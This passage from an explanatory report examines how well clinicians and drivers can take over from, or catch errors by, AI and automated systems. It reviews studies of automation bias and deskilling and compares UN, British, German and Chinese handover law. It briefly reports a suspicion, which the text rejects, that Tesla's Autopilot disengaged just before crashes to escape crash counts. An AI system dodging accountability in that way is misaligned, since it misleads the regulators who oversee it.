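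She recommended practice, either by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift or on a simulator. She thought practice would not be enough when a failure takes only seconds and gives no earlier sign. In that case the response has to be automatic, and if nobody can build a reliable automatic response, she argued that people should not build the process where the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Version B unfolds over minutes, but the drug's delay puts it close to the point where practice is not enough.

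### Do clinicians lose the skill?

Bainbridge argued mainly from factories and flight decks, but a study of colonoscopy has since offered some evidence from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination, and it then ran on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

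The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. That would be a serious loss, because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers.

It is much less certain that the AI caused this. The study was a before-and-after comparison, and more than the software changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period. The doctors were therefore busier and may have been seeing different patients. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent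 withdrawing the scope, which is when most of the searching happens, so they could not check whether the doctors had started to hurry. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advised against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

In the same study, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI switched on, down from 28.4% before they had it. If the software helps, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues think it more likely that the doctors' own performance had dropped and the AI made up only part of the loss. If so, randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with unaided doctors whose performance it had already worsened. The study's data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

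Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have been less attentive on days without the software, and Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest reduced motivation and focus as possible causes. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that staff need when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that the study was hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

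If the effect is real, its cause matters for handovers. A reminder might restore a doctor's attention within minutes, but a lost skill would take weeks of practice to rebuild, which is too long once an alarm has sounded.

### The missing measurement

The Polish doctors worked without AI from the start of an examination and had no alarm to answer, so the study is evidence of how well clinicians perform without AI, but not of how quickly they can take over mid-task. There appear to be very few published measurements of how long clinicians need to take control from a running AI system, even for blood-pressure controllers, where a delay of minutes matters.

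A manufacturer choosing a lead time for a hospital device is therefore likely to rely on figures from drivers, who sit in front of their controls and whose brakes work almost at once. Ong and colleagues suggest unannounced breaks from AI to test whether staff who routinely use it can still manage without it. A hospital that ran such breaks, with a second clinician standing by to protect the patient, could time each stage of the takeover and record the slowest responses.

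## Can clinicians notice that an AI system is failing when nothing warns them?

After an alarm, a clinician knows that something is wrong. When an AI system fails silently, the clinician has to recognize a wrong output from signs that look ordinary, after hundreds of correct outputs. Psychologists call this a detection problem. Overriding a wrong output is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Overriding a correct output is a false alarm, which here means an error by the clinician, not an alert from a machine.

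### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A clinician overrides 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

| | AI wrong (20) | AI right (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician overrides | 12 hits | 98 false alarms |
| Clinician accepts | 8 misses | 882 correct acceptances |

Only 12 of the clinician's 110 overrides (11%) were justified, because the system's errors are rare. If half of the recommendations had been wrong, the same clinician would have made 300 justified overrides and 50 unjustified ones, and would look like an excellent judge of the system. If the developer improves the system until only 2 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, the clinician will make about 83 unjustified overrides for each justified one.

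Being more careful doesn't solve this. In signal detection theory, the usual model of such judgements, every case produces some amount of doubt. Wrong outputs produce more doubt on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the clinician overrides when doubt passes a threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d prime") and measures how well the clinician can tell wrong outputs from right ones:

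*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A more suspicious clinician lowers the threshold, but *d′* stays the same unless the cue gets clearer.

| Clinician | Hits out of 20 | False alarms out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 | 98 |
| More suspicious | 18 | 392 |
| More trusting | 4 | 10 |
| As above, but with a weaker cue (*d′* = 0.5) | 4 | 98 |

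The clinician has to override 392 sound recommendations to catch 18 of the 20 errors, and few wards could work that way. Experience also teaches clinicians to override less often, because about nine in ten of their doubts turn out to be unfounded. *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) describes complacency as partly "learned carelessness" and argues that experts are no better protected from it than amateurs.

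The trade-off improves if the clinician can check an output before overriding it. At two minutes per check, checking all 110 doubtful recommendations would take 3 hours and 40 minutes and find 12 errors, or about 18 minutes per error found. That may well be worth the time if the check can show whether a recommendation is right.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of automation bias, acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system doesn't flag. Researchers have mostly tested the first, which is easier to set up in an experiment.

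In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*), 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate such a model's output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who had sound advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

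That average covers all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three with planted errors, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of those. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes the best-known earlier experiment, from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

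| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are very large, but they overstate the damage that bad advice does on its own, because the comparison is with good advice rather than with no advice. The errors were also far more frequent than a hospital would tolerate, and it isn't obvious how that affected the results. Readers who meet an error in nearly every third case have more chances to become suspicious than readers who meet one a week.

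*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. The AI made its own mistakes at a realistic rate. It was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), close to the 2% in the worked example. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of those 120 readings and gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93.

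Automation bias explains little of this. In 81 of the 93 matching errors, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the AI seems to have led the pathologist to abandon a correct diagnosis. The trial's totals imply that unaided pathologists were right in 83% of all readings, but in at most a third of the readings where the AI was wrong. The AI tended to fail on cases that people also find hard, so it and the pathologists often made the same mistake, and a human check catches fewer errors when that happens.

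Experience gave some protection in the mammography experiment, and more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. In that study, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable dropped from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each figure is based on only 30 readings, so the study shows that experts can resist false findings but is too small to show that they reliably do.

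Some researchers think that experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing tasks similar to their own work showed much less bias or none. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, the clearest form of automation bias occurred only about 7% of the time. But the radiologists and the Pakistani doctors were also doing familiar kinds of task, and wrong advice affected them badly.

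*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave readers human-written advice and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the readers less accurate whichever label it carried, so susceptibility to bad advice is not specific to advice from machines.

### When doctors do stop unsafe advice

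The strongest evidence that doctors catch dangerous output comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), a study in a simulated intensive-care room in London. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis. They examined a mannequin, read the chart and the monitor, and chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine before seeing what they believed was an AI's recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

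The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92% if it includes requests for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to the same result. In half of the unsafe cases, a researcher playing the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Only two doctors, both junior, were persuaded to accept an unsafe dose.

The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Those two rates give a *d′* of 1.5, almost the same as the hypothetical clinician's above. By this measure, the doctors were no better than that clinician at telling good advice from bad, and they caught more errors because they were more willing to stop recommendations. With 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations, they would catch about 17 and also stop 284 safe ones. This slightly understates the doctors' ability, because nobody knows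 the ideal dose in sepsis and their own choices varied widely, so some of those stops were reasonable disagreement.

The clinicians also had reason to be suspicious, because a third of the tool's recommendations were dangerous and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested it prospectively.

Several conditions probably helped. Each doctor had already committed to a dose, so an extreme recommendation stood out against it. They had a chart, a monitor and a patient to examine, none of which depended on the AI. They also had no time limit. Every doctor worked under the same conditions, so the experiment can't show how much each condition helped. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a separate study, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. The researchers caution that they may have had too few cases to detect a change in frequency.

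### Explanations, warnings and withheld answers

Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard, on the theory that a doctor who sees why an AI recommends a dose can spot faulty reasoning. The London experiment tested this by showing four kinds of explanation beside each recommendation, including the patient data that had most influenced it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked.

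The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. The doctors fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones. This difference could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a real effect. The doctors still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations.

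Festor and colleagues report that doctors looked back at the monitor or the chart no more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. The doctors apparently noticed that the dose was odd but did not investigate why. This is worrying for silent failures, because noticing an odd dose is enough to reject it but would not reveal a faulty sensor.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that AI explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

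Pointing to the doubtful answers seems to work better. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't separate the effects of the two aids because it combined them. The traffic light can warn doctors of a failure they might otherwise miss, as long as the other models don't make the same mistake. For example, if all three models used a blood pressure reading from the same slipped sensor, they would approve the same wrong dose.

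A system can also withhold low-confidence answers, as in the deferral rule for image readers. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judged three cases alone and then six with AI. Some saw every prediction, while others saw only a selection. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more false negatives, where a clinician misses a condition that the patient has. Clinicians may have missed more conditions because they took a withheld prediction as reassurance.

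### Rejecting good advice

Clinicians who distrust an AI system make errors too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases with or without access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the doctors with access had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access. The doctors with access evidently missed much of its good advice, either because they dismissed it or because they didn't know how to ask for it.

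The lung pathology trial shows the same error on a larger scale. Its totals imply that pathologists reached a wrong diagnosis in about 366 of the 5,144 readings where the AI was right. They were right in 26 of the 120 readings where it was wrong. Pathologists therefore wrongly departed from the AI about 14 times for each time they rightly did so, a worse ratio than the eight to one in the worked example. An instruction to be more sceptical of the AI would probably have caused more wrong diagnoses among these patients than it prevented.

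Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object to measuring reliance by counting how often clinicians accept or reject AI advice. On a ward, clinicians may follow part of a recommendation, and wrong advice may lead them to order a test that helps the patient anyway. This is a fair criticism of diagnostic experiments, which usually don't let clinicians order a repeat scan. It applies less to a machine that is already changing the dose, because a clinician who does nothing has in effect accepted every change.

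Evidence from routine care is much thinner. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were copying the AI's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but such a test would not detect a doctor who copied one serious error in 200 notes.

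Older evidence on alarms suggests how people's thresholds change over time. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five American intensive-care units for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, and 89% of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they examined were false. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety warnings in prescribing software.

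A high override rate doesn't prove carelessness, because ignoring a false alarm is the right response. But staff then apply the same low expectations to real alarms. These figures come from simple monitors and rule-based software, and research on AI alerts is only starting. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, for example, surveyed nurses in a 1,140-bed Romanian hospital in 2025, but it measured their intentions rather than how often they overrode alerts.

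### Would anyone catch the slipped sensor?

In version C of the blood-pressure case, the sensor has dropped 20 cm, and the nurse's only cues are a falling dose and a cuff reading 10 mmHg below the display. The cuff alarm is off or set low, which is understandable on a unit with 187 alarms per bed per day.

The cuff is the better cue because it doesn't depend on the faulty sensor, but gaps of this size between the cuff and sensor readings are common. Suppose, using invented figures, that the sensor has dropped this far in 2% of patients, and that a gap of 10 mmHg or more appears in 80% of those patients and 30% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, 16 would have a gap and a dropped sensor, and 294 would have a gap and a correctly placed one, so a nurse who sees a gap and assumes the sensor is correctly placed would be right about 95% of the time.

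But the nurse can check the sensor's height in perhaps half a minute, without first deciding which reading to believe. Checking all 310 patients would take about two and a half hours and find 16 dropped sensors, which is less than ten minutes of checking for each one. That is a short time to spend catching an error that can kill, so a nurse should check even when they think the sensor is probably fine, though a busy nurse might not.

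The 83% from the London experiment is a poor guide to whether the nurse in version C would notice the failure. Those doctors chose a dose first, then answered a direct question about one extreme recommendation, and their monitor was accurate. The nurse has not chosen a dose or been asked for an opinion. The dose has drifted down in small steps that each look reasonable, and the number that staff trust most is wrong. Clinicians who have stopped adjusting the drug by hand may also have a weaker sense of what dose to expect.

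No published experiment appears to have tested this situation, so any estimate is a judgement. A competent nurse with two patients at night would probably not act on the first look. A doctor who came to review the patient, worked out a suitable dose before looking at the pump and then did an examination would have a much better chance of noticing the failure. Cold hands and falling urine output don't fit a patient who needs less norepinephrine.

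If each look had an independent 20% chance of prompting a check of the sensor, four looks would catch the fault 59% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, because a nurse who has blamed the first gap on a badly fitting cuff will tend to explain the next one the same way. A colleague arriving for the next shift, who hasn't settled on an explanation, may be more likely to check the sensor.

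## How does road law divide responsibility between an automated car and its driver?

Lawmakers who let cars drive themselves have to decide in advance what the person in the driving seat must notice and how quickly they must act. Most start from J3016, a scale of driving automation from the engineering standards body SAE International. The scale runs from 0 to 5, and the boundary that matters for handovers is between Levels 2 and 3.

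At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly and correct any errors, even if the car gives no warning. At Level 3, called conditional automation, the car does all the driving within its operating domain, the conditions in which its maker has shown that it works. The driver, now called a fallback user, may look away but must be ready to respond to a takeover request.

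Under J3016, a Level 3 fallback user should also react, without any request, to an evident mechanical failure that a person can feel through the car, such as a broken tie rod in the steering. So the scale does rely on people to act on some cues by themselves, though only strong ones.

### A Level 3 handover, second by second

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving cars that keep themselves in lane at Level 3. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records.

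The regulation first restricts the system to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available, the car must have passed its own checks, and its data recorder must be working. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. The current limit is 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes by themselves while making an emergency stop.

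When one of these conditions lapses, the car must issue a takeover request. It must also do so as soon as it detects a fault or an unexpected problem, such as missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. Suppose this happens at 130 km/h and the driver does nothing. If the car holds its speed until it has to stop, the handover goes like this:

| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
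|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, switches off any film on the built-in screen and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts to stop by itself, with hazard lights on | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill, after braking at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

The regulation calls the last stage a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or just its own lane. It stays there with its hazard lights on, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start.

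When the car knows about an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must make the request early enough to stop before reaching it if nobody responds. On the figures above, that means at least 19 seconds and 524 metres before the exit.

Ten seconds is far longer than the average takeover in the driving studies described earlier, but some drivers in those studies took about 20 seconds when nothing hurried them. If the driver does not respond in time, the regulation requires the car to stop. The exception is a severe failure, for example in the brakes or the power supply, when the car may begin its stop at once. The regulation allows for the possibility that a car in this state can no longer meet the other requirements.

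If the driver grips the wheel in response to a takeover request but doesn't steer, brake or accelerate, the car hands over control only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for instance from the direction of their gaze. Most of the takeover experiments lacked this check on readiness.

The car also monitors the driver before any handover begins. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep at 130 km/h could therefore travel for 30 + 15 + 10 + 9 = 64 seconds, or a little over two kilometres, before the car stops. A good camera would detect closed eyes much sooner, but the regulation allows this delay because the car is supposed to be driving safely throughout.

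Under this scheme, the carmaker is responsible if the system fails without warning the driver. The system must recognise every situation in which it needs to return control, and it must check itself continuously. A recorder logs each request, the reason for it and the moment the driver takes over, timed to within one second. Investigators can use the log to establish who was in control, but it doesn't record what the driver could see.

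In June 2026 the same UN forum adopted broader rules for automated driving, including cars with no driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the manufacturer must make a safety case showing that its system poses no unreasonable risk. A draft of these rules set no minimum lead time and left manufacturers to justify their own. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, records that negotiators amended the fallback requirements before adoption, so the final text may differ on this point.

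### Britain: no duty to act until the car asks

Regulation 157 governs the automated car, but national law must still determine the legal position of the person in the seat when something goes wrong. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does this by creating a legal role, the user-in-charge, for someone who is in a position to control the car while it drives itself.

The Act calls a takeover request a transition demand, and the time that the user has to respond is the transition period. Section 7 obliges the government to set requirements that secure five things, as far as is reasonably practicable:

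1. Anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including disabled users.
2. The transition period is long enough to prepare for taking control and to take it.
3. The car goes on driving itself safely and legally during that period.
4. The car gives a second signal when the period ends.
5. The car deals safely with a user who hasn't taken control by then.

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, protects the user in return. Under section 47, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light while the user is reading on the built-in screen, the user has not committed that offence.

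The user can remain immune after taking control. Suppose the car swerves towards a barrier, the user seizes the wheel and the car hits a cyclist a second later. The user is still immune if the collision resulted from what the car did and the user, after taking over, drove as well as a careful and competent driver could have if taking over in the same situation.

Section 48 removes the immunity once the car has issued a proper transition demand and the transition period has ended. But it restores the immunity if the offence results from the car failing to meet the fifth requirement above, which is to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. A user who sleeps through the demand can therefore be prosecuted for what follows, unless that failure caused it. Smaller exceptions to the immunity cover unpaid tolls, a car that the user has left badly parked, and anyone who knowingly uses a system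 that has been tampered with to run outside its authorised conditions.

Losing the immunity does not make the user guilty. Under section 49, a user-in-charge counts as the driver for other purposes, such as licensing, but the car's behaviour is not attributed to the user unless the user in fact brought it about. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) more bluntly describes the user as responsible for the car's driving once the period is over. Courts will have to work out how far these two statements differ.

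The burden of proof depends on what the defendant argues. Defendants who claim immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended, so the car's log is important to them. If they argue instead that the car failed to cope safely when they didn't respond, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. This is sensible because a motorist can't easily prove what went wrong inside the software.

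Every authorised vehicle must also have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software company, with general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal for as long as it is in use. The entity must be of good repute and have the money to meet its obligations. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the government can fine the entity, order it to put things right or withdraw the car's authorisation.

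A separate 2018 law covers compensation. Milligan (2024) explains in *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that under this law the insurer pays people hurt by a car that was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to prove a software defect to be paid. Milligan, a barrister, also reads the 2024 Act as protecting the user from civil liability, but section 47 mentions only offences.

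Most of this is not yet in force. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that section 48 was not in force when the Act received Royal Assent. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* reports that provisions on tampering and unsuitable parts took effect in January 2026, and rules on permits for automated passenger services in May. The sections on transition demands and immunity were not among them. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's summary from late July, says much of the framework still awaits secondary legislation.

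The length of the transition period is one of the gaps. In a call for evidence that closed in March 2026, the Department for Transport asked whether the law should state a minimum, as Regulation 157 does, and what it should be. It asked whether the demand should vary with the situation or with the person, and whether every make of car should present it the same way. It also asked for evidence on how safely people resume driving, and for views on whether users need training and how often. The government had not responded by late July.

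### Germany: a duty to act on the obvious

Section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added in 2017, allows the driver of a highly automated car to turn away from the traffic and the controls but requires them to stay alert enough to take over. They must do so without delay when the car requests it, or when they recognise, or must recognise because of obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

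The second duty applies even when the car has not issued a request to take over. A driver whose car continues at speed into thick snow, well outside its operating domain, cannot simply wait for a signal.

These are two answers to the question of who should act when there are signs of trouble but no alarm. The table applies each to three invented cases and assumes the British provisions are in force.

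| What happens | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The car requests a takeover and the driver ignores it until the time runs out | Immunity ends, unless the car then fails to deal safely with the lack of response | The driver has breached the duty |
| Snow covers the lane markings, the car wanders and it issues no request | Immunity continues | The driver probably should have taken over |
| The car drifts slightly within its lane twice in a minute and issues no request | Immunity continues | Probably no duty yet, because nothing is obvious |

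German and British law probably lead to the same result in the third case, where the driver misses a weak cue. The driver has a good defence in Germany and, for a driving offence, doesn't need one in Britain. The two laws differ on strong cues that the car itself has missed.

The German rule is sensible, because it seems perverse to let a person go on reading when they can plainly see that the automated system can't cope. Under the British rule, they could do so without committing a driving offence. British law does punish the use of a car in a dangerous state, but only if the danger would already have been obvious to a careful user when they switched the system on.

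The difficulty with the German rule is that whoever decides what was obvious does so after a crash, with hindsight. The driver was entitled to look away, and someone reading an email may not notice snow that is obvious through the windscreen. A cautious driver would therefore glance up every few seconds, which is much of the monitoring that Level 3 was meant to remove. Drivers also can't tell beforehand how much attention will satisfy a court.

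The choice depends partly on how reliably the cars detect their own limits. If they rarely miss them, the German duty will prevent few crashes and mostly add legal risk for drivers. If they often miss them, drivers probably should not be looking away at all. There seem to be too few Level 3 cars on the road for crash records to settle this.

### China: the carmaker answers while the system is on

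Wu Ziye (武子晔, 2026), in *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai, describes a draft revision of China's national road traffic law that would divide responsibility by whether a car's automated driving function is active. Legislators received the draft for a first reading on 25 August 2026. If a car breaks traffic law while the function is active, the authorities would deal with the company that made or imported it. Cars with the function switched off, and cars that only assist the driver, would stay under the ordinary rules.

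The provision in China's draft traffic law concerns traffic violations. *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026) presents it as settling responsibility for crashes too. Cui Dongshu, a car-industry official whom Wu quotes, links it to crashes less directly, expecting it to provide a legal basis for deciding responsibility after accidents.

A mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, GB 44721-2026, is due to take effect in July 2027. Like Regulation 157, it requires the car to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. This monitoring also affects responsibility as well as safety, because a carmaker whose system can detect that the driver is asleep will struggle to argue that it reasonably relied on that driver.

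Activation is a less clear boundary for responsibility when the system switches itself off. Wu reports that the industry wants regulators to clarify what happens when a car leaves automated mode an instant before an accident. On a literal reading, the driver would then be in charge during a crash that nobody could prevent. The British Act expressly covers this case through the immunity that continues after the handover. It isn't yet clear whether the Chinese law will do the same.

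### What happens when the driver is supposed to be watching

The law is simpler for Level 2 cars because the person behind the wheel is still legally the driver. The cases show how much responsibility this places on someone who has had little to do for a long time.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car to run without a driver, which is well beyond Level 2. But the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had the same job as a Level 2 driver, which was to watch constantly and step in when needed. She was alone in the car because Uber had stopped putting a second employee in its test vehicles some months earlier.

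The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Its engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for a driver to react.

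Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and it named her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of risk, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against the complacency that automation causes. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

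Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system sold to the public. In 2022 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using it had hit stationary emergency vehicles or struck something at the scene of an earlier accident. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact.

This would not have kept Autopilot out of the regulator's own count, though some commentators took it as a trick for keeping the system out of crash statistics. The regulator includes any crash where such a system was running within the previous 30 seconds. The more serious problem is that a driver who waited to be told to take over had no usable time to respond. Yet where there was video, the regulator estimated that drivers could have seen the hazard for an average of eight seconds. They had time to act but mostly didn't,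 as research on complacency would predict.

When a collision is imminent, a Level 3 car approved under Regulation 157 must brake or swerve, and continue until the danger has passed or the driver switches the system off. It is not allowed to hand control back to the driver on the grounds that driving has become too hard.

The driver's responsibility at Level 2 doesn't always excuse the manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

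In August 2025 a federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* disagreed. It set compensatory damages at $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share came to about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

*Benavides* treats the driver's failure to watch as something a carmaker should foresee and design against, though one jury's division of fault doesn't bind another. That idea had no effect on the criminal proceedings after Tempe. The *Benavides* plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's marketing had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much.

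According to Simmons & Simmons, from January 2027 companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "autonomous" to market a car to British users unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. "Autopilot" isn't a protected term, though a separate offence of confusing users about what a car can do might cover it.

### Why carmakers are retreating from Level 3

Level 3 is legally better for drivers, but the companies that pioneered it in Europe are giving it up. According to S&P Global, BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year, and analysts expect Mercedes-Benz to drop Drive Pilot from the S-Class and EQS. Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025.

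Level 3 systems were hard to sell. They cost €6,000 to €7,000 and for a long time worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes later raised its limit to 95 km/h. Few countries had written Regulation 157 into national law, so a driver who crossed a border might lose the feature. The systems also regularly switched off and returned control to the driver. BMW's head of development said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable.

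Carmakers are investing in what the industry calls Level 2+. These cars can steer themselves on motorways with the driver's hands off the wheel, and some change lanes when the driver glances at a mirror, but the driver must keep watching the road. A separate regulation, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers these cars, and its text in the Official Journal of the European Union dates it to September 2024. S&P Global expects Level 2+ to spread much faster than Level 3 up to 2030.

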